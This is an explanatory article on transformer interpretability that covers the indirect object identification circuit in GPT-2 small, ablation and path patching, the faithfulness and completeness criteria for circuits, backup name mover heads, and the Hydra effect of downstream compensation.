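# Backup attention heads, incomplete circuits and head-level importance scores in transformers

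## Attention heads, circuits and the interventions used to find them

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain a neural network's behaviour in terms of its internal parts. For a language model, the explanation is often a circuit, a subset of the model's components and their connections that researchers claim produces a particular behaviour. Many circuits consist largely of attention heads, which move information from one place in a text to another. To test whether a head matters, researchers usually disable it and check whether the behaviour gets worse. But other heads, called backup heads, sometimes make up for part of the loss. As a result, a circuit can look complete while parts of it are missing, and a head that contributes a lot to the behaviour can look dispensable. Backup heads cause the same problem for a method that needs less computation, in which researchers ignore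 the connections and score each head's importance.

### How a transformer scores the next token

Most readers expect the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" to continue with "Mary". GPT-2 small, the 124-million-parameter version of a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, also predicts "Mary".

GPT-2 is a decoder-only transformer, like most large language models. It takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a score for every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next token. The model first turns each input token into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers that encodes the token's identity and position. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position. Every later component reads from the stream and adds its result to it.

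The stream then passes through a stack of layers, 12 in GPT-2 small, each made of an attention layer followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer. An attention layer consists of heads that run in parallel. GPT-2 small has 12 per layer, so 144 in all. At each position a head computes a query vector from the stream there and compares it with key vectors from that position and all earlier ones. A softmax, a function that turns any list of numbers into positive weights with a sum of one, converts the matches into attention weights. The head takes the average of a third set of vectors, the values, under those weights, multiplies it by an output matrix, and adds the result to the stream. In symbols, the head's output at position $i$ is

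$$h(x)_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_V\, x_j$$

where $x_j$ is what the head reads from the stream at position $j$, $A_{ij}$ is the attention weight from $i$ to $j$, and $W_V$ and $W_O$ are matrices learned in training. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, point out that two separate things happen in this formula. The weights $A_{ij}$ settle which position the information comes from. The product $W_O W_V$ settles what the head picks up there and in what form it arrives. A head with a large weight from the final "to" back to "Mary" can therefore carry the name to the position where the prediction takes place.

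An MLP layer applies a non-linear function to the vector at each position separately and adds the result at the same position, so it moves no information between positions.

After the last layer, the model normalises the stream vector (roughly, scales it to a standard size) and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a raw score, or logit, and a final softmax turns the logits into probabilities.

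### The indirect object task and the logit difference

The Mary and John sentence comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which calls the task indirect object identification, or IOI. Mary is the indirect object, and John is the subject, whose name occurs twice. A simple rule solves every such prompt: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the remaining one. The team filled 15 sentence templates with names from a list of 100 English first names, and with places and objects from short hand-made lists. Every word they filled in was one token long, so prompts from the same template line up position by position.

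They scored the model mainly by its logit difference, the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one:

$$\text{LD} = \text{logit}(\text{Mary}) - \text{logit}(\text{John})$$

Because of the softmax, $e^{\text{LD}}$ is the ratio of the two probabilities. Over 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small had a mean logit difference of 3.56 and gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. On a single prompt, a difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". The mean probability of the right name was only 49%, presumably because many other words can follow "gave a drink to".

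Of the usual measures, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, trust the logit difference most. A component that raises the logits of all names equally leaves the difference unchanged, so the measure reflects only what affects the choice between the right and wrong names. Adding 2 to the right name's logit always raises the difference by 2, but it can raise the probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on where the probability started. A count of right answers does not change at all until the ranking flips. However, the logit difference also rises when only the wrong name's logit falls. If the model strongly favours the wrong name at the start of an experiment, any intervention that damages the model indiscriminately will lower that name's logit and look like an improvement, so it is worth checking the two logits separately.

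GPT-2 small is tiny by current standards, but researchers still use the task. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), which proposes a method for finding backup heads, uses GPT-2 small on this task as a test case because earlier work had already documented both the main heads and their backups there.

### Head outputs as terms in a sum

Descriptions of attention layers usually stack the results of all heads into one long vector and multiply it by one large matrix, which makes the heads look entangled. Elhage and colleagues cut that matrix into one block per head and showed that the product is equal to a plain sum of separate head outputs. Since MLP layers add to the stream as well, the final vector at any position is

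$$x_{\text{final}} = x_0 + \sum_{\text{heads}} h + \sum_{\text{MLPs}} m$$

with $x_0$ the starting vector. This is why researchers can speak of one head's contribution at all. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of a component that always lowers the logit of a repeated name by 1. On the Mary and John prompt it adds 1 to the logit difference, whatever the other components add.

The sum is exact, but its terms depend on one another. A head in the tenth layer takes as input a stream that already contains the ninth layer's output. Removing an early head therefore deletes one term and may change many later ones, and backup behaviour arises through those changes.

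A second complication comes from the normalisation before the unembedding. GPT-2 uses layer normalisation, which Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, write as

$$\text{LN}(x) = \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma} \odot \gamma + \beta$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the numbers in the vector $x$, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned constants, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Most of this is harmless. Subtracting the mean, scaling by $\gamma$ and shifting by $\beta$ are fixed operations, and a researcher can absorb them into the neighbouring matrices. The division by $\sigma$ is different, because $\sigma$ depends on the whole vector and so on every component at once. Hold $\sigma$ at the value it had in the intact model and the contributions to a logit add up. Take a head's output away and $\sigma$ changes,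 which rescales the contribution of everything else.

Holding $\sigma$ fixed can cause large errors. Baroni and colleagues ran GPT-2 small on 1,000 stretches of ordinary text and estimated each head's contribution to the logit of the correct next token, with $\sigma$ held fixed. They then subtracted the head's output from the final stream, normalised again and measured the actual change. The estimates were off by about 49% of the average size of the true effect (95% confidence interval 30% to 66%). When they retrained the model to work without normalisation, the discrepancy fell to zero, which shows that the error came from the division by $\sigma$. This figure is for single logits. The error should be smaller for the logit difference, because any effect of the rescaling that is equal for both names cancels. Wang and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that some of their measurements on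 the IOI task were not properly scaled for this reason, and reported that the corrections they tried were complicated and led to similar results.

### What a circuit is

Wang and colleagues treat the model as a graph. Its nodes are the terms of the computation, such as heads, MLP layers and embeddings, and its edges are the interactions between them. A circuit is a subgraph responsible for some behaviour. To run a circuit alone, they knock out every node outside it and take the resulting logits. Other researchers have used finer graphs, whose nodes are meaningful directions in the model's vector space instead of whole heads.

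Identifying a circuit shows where in the network a behaviour is located, but explaining what the parts compute takes further work. The claim also holds only for a stated set of inputs, so a circuit for IOI covers only sentences built like the Mary and John sentence. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, define a behaviour by the dataset on which someone measures it, and warn that a part of the network with one role on one kind of text can have a very different role on another.

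### Ablation, activation patching and path patching

Ablation replaces a component's output to remove its contribution. The replacement may be zero, an average over many prompts, or a value from another input, and the choice affects the result. If a head copies "Mary" to the final position of the example prompt, ablating the head removes that copy, so the logit difference should fall.

Activation patching is more selective. *PatchLens* (2026) describes it as an experiment with two prompts and three runs of the model. The model runs once on each prompt, and in the third run an activation saved from one prompt replaces its counterpart in the other. For the running example, the second prompt could be "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", where the answer is "John". The experimenter saves a head's output on this prompt, inserts it into a run on the original prompt and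 measures how far the logit difference moves towards "John".

Patching gives more control than plain deletion. A head's output may encode that the text is English, that a name should come next, and which name it is, and zeroing the output destroys all of this. Patching changes only what differs between the two prompts. It can therefore find only components that respond to that difference, so the choice of the second prompt matters a lot. Swapping the giver, as above, singles out components that track which of the two people is the indirect object. Replacing all the names with three unrelated ones ("When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to") also removes the repetition on which the task depends, and Heimersheim and Nanda recommend this broader kind of change for finding all the relevant components.

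Even a careful patch leaves one thing open. Changing a head's output changes the input of everything downstream, so a drop in the logit difference may come from the head itself or from later heads that relied on it. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to tell these apart. It alters only the route from one head, the sender, to chosen receivers, which can be the inputs of later heads or the final residual stream. Their procedure goes as follows:

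1. Run the model on the original prompt and on the prompt with three unrelated names, and save the output of every head on both.
2. Run the original prompt again with every head held at its saved original output, except the sender, which gets its output from the other prompt. MLP layers and normalisations recompute as usual. Record the values that the receivers would now take.
3. Run the original prompt once more, give the receivers their recorded values, let everything after them respond, and measure the logit difference.

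Step 2 holds the other heads' outputs fixed, so the sender cannot affect the receiver through a third head. When the receiver is the final residual stream, the experiment removes the sender's direct contribution to predicting "Mary" at the end of the example prompt and leaves the output of every later head unchanged.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues extended the method from one sender to any set of routes. Their illustration is a network with two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, each of which adds its result to its input. Written out in full, with a separate label for each appearance of the input $x$, the output is

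$$f_1\big(f_0(x_3) + x_2\big) + f_0(x_1) + x_0$$

Each label marks the start of one route from input to output. Feeding the altered prompt into $x_3$ alone changes the route that passes through both layers in turn, but not the other three. This tests the claim that both layers matter but the second does not use the first layer's output. A list of important components could not express that claim.

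### Two supports under one shelf

If a shelf rests on two brackets and either could hold it alone, the shelf stays up when only one is removed. Anyone who tests the brackets one at a time will wrongly conclude that neither supports the shelf.

Head ablation has the same problem. In their review *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, Kadem and Zheng (2026) trace it to an assumption behind many tests of explanations, that removing component A has the same effect whether or not component B is present. When A and B do the same job, removing either one alone has a small effect but removing both has a large one, so no measurement on a single head will show how important the pair is.

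Restoring components in a corrupted run can find redundant components that corrupting them one at a time misses. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of a component C that works as long as A or B does. Corrupting either one alone changes nothing, but when everything is corrupted, restoring either one recovers the output. If C instead needs both A and B, corruption finds both and restoration finds neither. Backup heads don't fit the first case well, because a backup head contributes little until the head it backs up is removed. Its saved output from an intact run therefore contains little to restore.

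Heimersheim and Nanda note that backup heads usually replace only part of what a missing head supplied, so ablating an important head still tends to have some effect. The backups are harder to find by ablating one head at a time, because they contribute little while the model is intact. The obvious remedy is to ablate heads in groups, but the number of possible groups grows quickly with group size. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples.

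## What a complete circuit is, and how backup heads were found

Wang and colleagues came across backup heads while checking whether they had overlooked any heads in their account of how GPT-2 small picks "Mary" in the example prompt. They already knew which heads did the same job, so they could remove all of those together instead of trying thousands of pairs and triples.

Wang and colleagues' finished circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 heads, in seven classes. They counted 28 in their abstracts for a 2022 workshop and for ICLR 2023, a machine-learning conference, but the full paper lists 26.

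### How the circuit picks the name

The team worked backwards from the output, using path patching to find the heads that directly affect the logits, then the heads those depend on, and so on. The computation is easier to follow in the order the model performs it.

The circuit begins at the second "John". Duplicate-token heads attend from there to the first "John" and write its position into the residual stream. Induction heads get the same information in two steps. First, a previous-token head in an earlier layer records at "went", the word after the first "John", that the preceding word was "John". An induction head at the second "John" then matches on that information and attends to "went". Researchers already knew that induction heads help continue repeated text. If B followed A earlier, the head raises the logit of B when A appears again. In this circuit, their output instead marks "John"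 as a repeated name and indicates where it first appeared. Wang and colleagues did not work out how the heads do this.

To check these roles outside the task, they ran the model on a sequence of random tokens followed by an exact copy. Two of the duplicate-token heads were among the three heads that attended most to a token's earlier occurrence. Two of the induction heads were among the five that attended most to the token after that occurrence. The other heads in both classes have less distinct attention patterns.

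The next heads, called S-inhibition heads (S for the subject, John), act at the final position, the word "to". On average they put 0.51 of their attention on the second "John", and they move what the earlier heads wrote there to the final position. This changes the query vectors of the heads in the last stage, so they attend less to "John".

The S-inhibition heads carry two kinds of information: which name is the repeated one, and where it first occurred. To separate the two, Wang and colleagues replaced these heads' outputs with outputs from altered prompts, in which the name, the position or both were wrong. A simple sum approximates the resulting logit differences, with a mean error of 7% of the baseline:

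$$\text{LD} \approx 2.31\, S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\, S_{\text{tok}}$$

Here $S_{\text{pos}}$ is 1 if the position information is right and −1 if it is reversed, and $S_{\text{tok}}$ is 1 for the right name, 0 for a random one and −1 if the two names are swapped. Position therefore counts more than twice as much as the name. Reversing both changed the measured logit difference from 3.55 to −3.16, so the model preferred "John" almost as strongly as it had preferred "Mary". Most of the position information comes from the duplicate-token and induction heads. When the team replaced those heads' outputs with outputs from prompts with altered positions, the drop in logit difference was at least 88% as large as when they altered the S-inhibition heads directly.

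Three name mover heads then produce the answer. They attend from "to" back to "Mary", with an average weight of 0.59, and copy the name they attend to. To test the copying separately, Wang and colleagues took the residual stream at a name's position after the first MLP layer, multiplied it by a head's value and output matrices and then by the unembedding, and checked whether the name was among the five highest logits. The name was in the top five more than 95% of the time for all three name movers, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

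Two other heads, the negative name movers, attend to names in the same way but lower the logit of the name they attend to, so they work against the right answer. (Why a model would have such heads is a question for the mechanisms of compensation.)

The full list is as follows. Head 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9, and both counts start at zero.

| Class | Heads | Position | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
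| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | word after the first "John" | adds which word came before |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" | signals the repetition and its position |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" | the same, by way of the previous-token heads |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | final "to" | turns attention away from "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | final "to" | raises the logit of "Mary" |
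| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | final "to" | lowers the logit of "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | final "to" | raises the logit of "Mary" once the name movers are gone |

### Removing all the name movers

Wang and colleagues suspected that they had missed some copies, because every class in the circuit has more than one member. They therefore ablated all three name movers at once, replacing each head's output with its average over prompts built from the same template but with three unrelated names. They used unrelated names because an average over ordinary IOI prompts would still have contained the information that one name is repeated.

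The three name movers have the largest positive direct effects on the logit difference of any heads in the model. Removing them reduced this difference by only 5%. *Conditional Co-Ablation* repeated the removal in a different setup and reported a larger but still modest drop of 0.28 from a baseline of 2.57, or about 11%.

Wang and colleagues then repeated the path patching experiment on the model without its name movers. Heads whose direct effects had slightly favoured the right answer were now the main contributors to it. The negative name movers now worked against it less, and one of them, 10.7, worked in its favour. The team took the heads that had a positive effect and did not already belong to another class, and called the eight strongest backup name movers.

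Before the removal, these eight heads had not all behaved alike:

- Four (9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10) closely resembled name movers in what they attended to and what they wrote.
- Two (10.2 and 11.9) attended equally to "Mary" and the first "John" and copied both.
- One (11.2) attended more to the first "John" and mostly copied that.
- One (9.7) attended to the second "John" and seemed to copy the subjects of clauses.

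A researcher who searched the intact model for weaker versions of the name movers might have found the first four. Heads 11.2 and 9.7 would have been poor candidates, since copying "John" lowers the logit difference. Wang and colleagues did not establish the mechanism behind the compensation. They guessed that it came from dropout, the practice of randomly disabling parts of a network during training, but later work contradicted that guess.

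### Three criteria for a circuit

If the team had stopped after the first round of path patching, their circuit would have had 18 heads and looked finished. They proposed three criteria to check for such omissions more systematically.

Call the full model $M$ and the circuit $C$. Let $F(C)$ be the average logit difference when every head outside the circuit is ablated, so that $F(M)$ is the intact model's 3.56. A circuit is faithful if it performs about as well as the model, which means that

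$$|F(M) - F(C)|$$

is small. Wang and colleagues show with a toy example why this is not enough. Suppose a model contains two identical circuits, $C_1$ and $C_2$, that share no parts and run side by side, and an OR operation combines their results. To put numbers on it, say that the logit difference is 3 as long as at least one of them works and 0 otherwise. Then $C_1$ alone scores 3, exactly like the model. It is perfectly faithful, and it leaves out half of the mechanism.

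Completeness is the requirement that the circuit and the model also match after losing the same parts. For every subset $K$ of the circuit, the incompleteness score

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

should be small, where $C \setminus K$ is the circuit without the parts in $K$. If $K$ is empty, this is the faithfulness score again. To show that $C_1$ is incomplete, take $K = C_1$. The circuit has nothing left and scores 0. The model still has $C_2$ and scores 3, so the incompleteness score is 3.

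With completeness alone, one could simply declare the whole model to be the circuit. Minimality rules this out by requiring every part to be necessary in at least one situation. For each part $v$ of the circuit there should be some set $K$ of other parts for which

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

is large. In the toy example, let the proposed circuit be $C_1$ and $C_2$ together, and let $v$ be a part of $C_1$. Removing $v$ from the otherwise intact circuit changes nothing, because $C_2$ still works. But if $K = C_2$, the circuit depends entirely on $C_1$, and removing $v$ takes the score from 3 to 0. The freedom to choose $K$ matters a lot for backup heads, which would fail any test that removed them one at a time from an intact circuit.

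The toy model is a simpler case than the name movers and their backups because both of its circuits are always fully active, while a backup head is not. Wang and colleagues also doubt that training would produce perfectly redundant parts. They think redundancy is more likely to appear in studies like theirs, which look at a narrow slice of the training text.

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same example to explain why common automatic methods for finding circuits miss parts of them. A greedy search ablates one connection after another and permanently discards any whose removal changes the loss little. At an OR, it discards the first branch because the second still works. Removing the second branch would then have a large effect, so the search keeps it. Which branch ends up in the circuit depends only on the order of the search.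 Faster methods estimate each connection's effect from gradients in the intact model, and these find neither branch. In GPT-2 small on the IOI task, Chen and colleagues report that connections joined by an OR come almost exclusively from components with the same function, as one would expect if they back each other up.

### How faithful the circuit is

The circuit's logit difference is 0.46, or 13%, lower than the full model's. The often quoted figure of 87% is the circuit's logit difference as a share of the full model's.

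That number depends a good deal on how it is measured. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested the same circuit with small changes in procedure. Wang and colleagues had ablated whole heads at the token positions where the circuit does not use them. When Miller and colleagues instead cut the individual connections outside the circuit, the score rose. At specific token positions, the median score was well above 100%, meaning that the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. They find this especially worrying because Wang and colleagues claimed to have found a set of connections at specific positions. Ablating at every token position lowered the score, as did replacing outputs with values from another prompt instead of an average. Even including more prompts in the average raised the score.

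The figures in the original paper are not quite consistent either. The paper puts the circuit at 87% of the full model's logit difference of 3.56, which is about 3.10. But an appendix table lists 2.62 for the circuit with nothing removed, which would be 74%. Wang and colleagues do not comment on the gap.

The scores also vary widely from prompt to prompt. In the experiments by Miller and colleagues, the middle half of the scores spans up to 50%, and a few outliers reach tens of thousands of percent. Scores that large are possible when the full model gives the two names nearly equal logits. For example, if the model's logit difference on a prompt is 0.01 and the circuit's is 2, the circuit recovers 20,000%. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences first and then took the ratio, which keeps such prompts from dominating. Taking the ratio on each prompt and then averaging gives a substantially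 higher figure. With either method, the average can be good even if the circuit overshoots on some prompts and fails on others, so 87% is weak evidence that the circuit works like the model on any particular sentence.

### How complete it is

Completeness is hard to check in full because the definition covers every subset of the circuit. A circuit of 26 heads has $2^{26}$ subsets, about 67 million, and each one requires measuring both the circuit and the model over a sample of prompts. At one second per measurement, this would take more than four years, and each additional head doubles the time.

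Wang and colleagues therefore tested a selection, removing ten random subsets and each whole class of heads in turn. All the resulting incompleteness scores were small. Removing whole classes is the more demanding test, since it is the kind of removal that had revealed the backups.

Then they searched for subsets on which the circuit would do badly. The search started from an empty set. At each step, it drew ten random heads from the circuit and added the one whose removal changed the circuit's logit difference most. They ran the search ten times and kept the five sets with the highest incompleteness scores. The highest was 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. The faithfulness figure is also 87%, but this is a coincidence. Since the search was greedy and partly random, worse sets may exist.

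After the removal of $K$, the circuit and the model differ only in the parts outside the circuit, which are the other 118 heads and the circuit's own heads at positions where the circuit does not use them. These parts make a difference of 0.46 while the circuit is intact and 3.09 when the worst set is removed. This increase is the same pattern that revealed the backup name movers.

Wang and colleagues list small sets of four to seven heads that mix classes. One contains two name movers, two induction heads and a previous-token head. They could not interpret most of these sets and left them to future work. My guess from the numbers is that removing heads at several stages at once makes other heads contribute that do not when any single class is removed.

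The team also built a naive circuit for comparison. It has 13 heads: the name movers, the S-inhibition heads, the previous-token heads, two induction heads and two duplicate-token heads. It leaves out the backup heads and the negative name movers. Its logit difference is within 0.1 of the full model's, so by this measure it is slightly more faithful than the full circuit, which has twice as many heads. This is probably partly because it omits the two negative name movers. In the appendix table, removing them from the full circuit raises its logit difference from 2.62 to 4.07, and an increase that large can offset the loss of many other heads.

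The two circuits differ in completeness on the easier tests. When the team removed random subsets or whole classes of heads, the model did much better than what was left of the naive circuit. For instance, the model has backups that can replace the name movers when they are removed, but the naive circuit doesn't. On the greedily chosen sets, however, both circuits had similarly high incompleteness scores. The additional heads make the account more robust against removals the researchers thought of, but don't help much against the worst ones the search found.

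Any sample of subsets may miss the bad ones, so some later researchers have replaced the definition. Chen and colleagues adopt a version in which a circuit is complete if removing all of it from the model ruins performance. Testing this takes one comparison instead of 67 million. The new definition also correctly classifies $C_1$ in the toy example as incomplete, since removing $C_1$ does no damage because $C_2$ takes over.

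The new criterion is also easier to satisfy in another respect. If a behaviour needs two components, removing either one is enough to ruin it. Chen and colleagues prove that the smallest circuit that is complete in this sense therefore needs to include only one of the connections in such a group. To show that nothing necessary is missing, a circuit must also pass the faithfulness test. And since the criterion involves removing everything at once, it does not test what happens when a few heads from different classes are removed, which is where the IOI circuit did worst.

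### Whether every head is needed

To show minimality, Wang and colleagues had to find a suitable set $K$ for each of the 26 heads. The rest of the head's own class was usually enough. Every head passed, meaning that removing it changed the logit difference by at least 1% of the full model's value.

That criterion is easy to meet, and it counts changes in either direction. With name movers 9.9 and 10.0 removed, the circuit's logit difference was 1.91. Removing 9.6, the last name mover, raised it to 2.11, so 9.6 meets the criterion even though the circuit did better without it.

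The table gives a rough idea of how much each backup head contributes. With all the name movers removed, the logit difference was 2.11. The team then removed six of the backups one by one, and it fell to 0.81. Removing head 11.2, which had mostly copied "John" in the intact model, caused the largest change, 0.42. Removing head 9.0, which had closely resembled a name mover, changed the logit difference by only 0.04. The two measurements use different sets $K$, so they are not strictly comparable, but they give little reason to think that a head's behaviour in the intact model predicts how much it will contribute as a backup.

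### What the circuit leaves out

All of these tests concern attention heads. Wang and colleagues left the MLP layers running throughout because only heads can move a name from one position to another. In a separate check, they ablated the MLP layers one at a time and found that only the first mattered much. But when they removed all the MLP layers except the first, the logit difference dropped to −1.1, which means the model preferred the wrong name. The model therefore needs the later MLP layers as a group, although it can do without any one of them. These layers may compensate for one another, or each may do a small part of the work. The paper does not establish which, and a full account of how GPT-2 small does this task would have to include them.

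The number of backup heads also depends on how they were selected. Wang and colleagues counted a head as a backup only if it had a direct effect above 2% after they removed the name movers, a threshold they call arbitrary, and did not already belong to another class. The second condition excluded some S-inhibition heads and the negative name mover 10.7, even though their direct effects were positive after the removal. The team reports that the exact choice of backups makes little difference to how the circuit behaves.

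This matters more for later work that treats the eight heads as ground truth. *Conditional Co-Ablation*, for example, judges methods by how well they rank these eight above the 133 other candidates. This gives head 9.0 as much weight as 11.2 and penalizes a method for ranking 10.7 highly, even though that head did change in the direction of the right answer. The list also covers only heads that respond to the loss of the name movers. Wang and colleagues report no equivalent search after removing the S-inhibition or induction heads, and the high incompleteness scores for mixed sets suggest that such a search would have found more backup heads.

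## Direct effect and total effect as measures of importance

Wang and colleagues found that the name movers' large direct effects poorly predicted how much removing these heads would hurt performance. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) measured both direct effects and the effects of removal in every layer of a much larger model, and in most layers the two did not match.

### Definitions and a small example

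McGrath and colleagues treat a language model as a causal model. The prompt $u$ comes from outside, and every component's output follows from the prompt and the components before it. In the notation of causal inference, $do(Z = z')$ means that an experimenter sets component $Z$ to the value $z'$, whatever its inputs would have produced. Let $Y$ be the output of interest, for instance the logit of "Mary". The total effect of replacing $Z$'s natural value with $z'$ is

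$$\text{TE} = Y(u \mid do(Z = z')) - Y(u)$$

Every component after $Z$ recomputes its output, so the change can spread. To get the direct effect, the experimenter also holds all the other components, $M$, at the values $m(u)$ that they had in the intact model:

$$\text{DE} = Y(u \mid do(Z = z',\; M = m(u))) - Y(u)$$

This leaves only the route from $Z$ straight to the output.

Suppose a logit is the sum of contributions from layer A, a later layer B and the rest of the model, and B contributes more when A's output is missing.

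| Run | A | B | Rest | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| A ablated, B responds | 0 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| A ablated, B held at its intact value | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| A intact, B set to its value after the ablation | 3 | 3 | 2 | 8 |

Ablating A has a direct effect of 3 − 6 = −3 but a total effect of only 5 − 6 = −1, because B's contribution rises by 2. If B had instead relied on A, and its contribution had dropped from 1 to 0, the total effect would have been −4, which is larger in magnitude than the direct effect.

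The last row gives A's indirect effect, the part of the change that passes through other components, as 8 − 6 = +2. The direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect in this example only because the contributions add up. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013) gives a more general relation, in which the total effect equals the indirect effect minus the direct effect of the reverse change, from the new value back to the old one.

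Some components matter a lot but have no direct effect. The duplicate-token heads in the IOI circuit act at the second "John", so they can affect the prediction only through later heads that carry their information to the final position. Ablation can find such heads, which a search for direct effects would miss.

The direct effects that Wang and colleagues measured with path patching differ slightly from this definition. Their procedure held the other heads fixed but let the MLP layers respond, and those layers respond quite a lot.

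### Reading a layer through the unembedding

Direct effects are cheap to estimate because the logits are almost a plain sum. McGrath and colleagues, who worked at Google DeepMind, used a model with 7 billion parameters and 32 layers from the company's Chinchilla family. It uses RMSNorm, a simpler relative of layer normalisation that divides the vector by its root mean square $\sigma$ and doesn't subtract the mean. Write $a_l$ and $m_l$ for what attention layer $l$ and MLP layer $l$ add at the final position. The logits are then

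$$\pi = \frac{1}{\sigma}\Big(x_0 + \sum_l (a_l + m_l)\Big)\, G\, W_U$$

where $G$ is a learned scaling and $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix. Now replace $a_l$ with some other value $\tilde{a}_l$, and hold $\sigma$ and all the other layers fixed. The logits change by

$$\text{DE} = \frac{1}{\sigma}\,\tilde{a}_l\, G\, W_U - \frac{1}{\sigma}\, a_l\, G\, W_U$$

Each term is the result of passing one layer's output through the unembedding by itself, a technique called the logit lens. If the replacement output comes from a prompt with a different answer, it does not specifically raise the original answer's logit, so its term is close to zero. The direct effect of ablating the layer is then approximately the layer's own term with the sign reversed. For example, a layer whose term is +3 for the answer has a direct effect of about −3.

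One run of the intact model gives the direct effect of every layer. Measuring the total effect takes a separate run for each layer, in which the experimenter ablates that layer and lets everything after it change in response.

The fixed $\sigma$ makes the reading only approximate, as Baroni and colleagues showed for GPT-2 small. McGrath and colleagues don't report the size of the error in Chinchilla. They measure the logit of the token the intact model ranks highest, minus the average logit over the vocabulary. Unlike the difference between the logits of the right and wrong answers, this measure can change when both logits rise or fall by the same amount. If an MLP layer lowers the logits of all sports equally, it counts as suppressing "baseball", even though the logit for "baseball" stays just as far above those of the other sports.

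### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues found that, for most prompts and layers, ablating a layer had a smaller effect on the answer than the layer's direct contribution. This is unexpected because ablation removes that contribution and may also break later layers that depend on the ablated one. The two measures were also poorly correlated, except in the late layers.

Their prompts came from Counterfact, a dataset of factual statements such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", where the answer is "baseball". For each of 1,209 prompts, they ablated every attention layer and every MLP layer, one at a time, at the final token position. They took replacement values from 15 other prompts in the dataset and averaged the 15 effects, because single replacements gave very noisy results. Values from other prompts really occur in the model, whereas a vector of zeros may be unlike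 anything the later layers received in training.

To find out why the ablations did less damage than expected, they projected every layer's output through the unembedding again after each ablation. Ablating a layer can only change the outputs of later layers. In one example, they ablated attention layer 18, and the contribution of attention layer 20 rose substantially, while the other attention layers hardly changed. Many of the MLP layers had been lowering the answer's logit, and now lowered it less.

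McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when it loses one. They admit in a footnote that the name isn't quite accurate, because sometimes only one head becomes more important, and the ablation still does some damage on average.

For an ablation of attention layer $k$, they define the compensatory effect as the sum of all the changes in direct effect downstream:

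$$\text{CE} = \sum_{l = k+1}^{L} \Delta\text{DE}(a_l) + \sum_{l = k}^{L} \Delta\text{DE}(m_l)$$

Each $\text{DE}$ is a layer's output read through the unembedding, and $\Delta$ is the change in that value, after the ablation minus before. The MLP sum starts at $k$ because each MLP layer follows the attention layer with the same number. As long as $\sigma$ stays fixed, the total effect is the direct effect plus the compensatory effect, or −1 = −3 + 2 in the example above.

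For each attention layer, the team then fitted a line relating compensation to direct effect across the prompts. The slope is the fraction of the lost contribution that comes back. It was below one at every layer past layer 13, so compensation was incomplete. At the middle layers, where the response was strongest, about 70% of the lost logit came back.

The relationship was tightest at layer 23, where compensation explained 92% of the variance in the downstream changes. The high figure means that the response was regular: the more an attention layer had contributed to an answer, the more the later layers compensated for its loss. It doesn't mean that they recovered 92% of the loss. If they always replaced exactly half of what was missing, the fit would be perfect and the slope would be 0.5.

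Early layers have large total effects but almost no direct effects, because they influence the output through later layers. The total effects of the last layers are mostly direct, because few layers come after them that could change in response.

This affects automated searches, which were the team's original interest. A search that ranks components by how much damage ablating them does will rank many of them too low. But compensation is usually partial, so the ranking still carries some information.

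### A later layer takes over, or a later layer subtracts less

The 70% combines two responses that have different implications. McGrath and colleagues separate them with a toy model that has a single input $u$. A component $x$ equals $u$ unless someone intervenes, and the output is

$$y = x + f(x, u)$$

They then ask which functions $f$ would leave $y$ unchanged when someone sets $x$ to zero. One is erasure:

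$$f(x,u) = -x$$

The other is self-repair, in a narrower sense than usual:

$$f(x,u) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } x = u \\ u & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose $u = 3$. With erasure, the output is 3 − 3 = 0 in the intact model and 0 − 0 = 0 after the ablation. With self-repair, it is 3 + 0 = 3 before the ablation and 0 + 3 = 3 after. In both cases the total effect is zero and the direct effect is −3. The total effect is the fairer measure of $x$'s importance under erasure, because $x$ never influenced the output. Under self-repair, the total effect doesn't reflect that $x$ produced the output in the intact model.

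In the Chinchilla example above, attention layer 20 looks like self-repair, and the late MLP layers look like partial erasure. Partial erasure can produce a 70% recovery without any backup. If $x = 3$ and $f(x,u) = -0.7x$, the output is 0.9 in the intact model and 0 after the ablation. The direct effect is −3, and 2.1 of it is recovered because the erasure disappears along with $x$. No other component has replaced $x$, whose net contribution was only 0.9.

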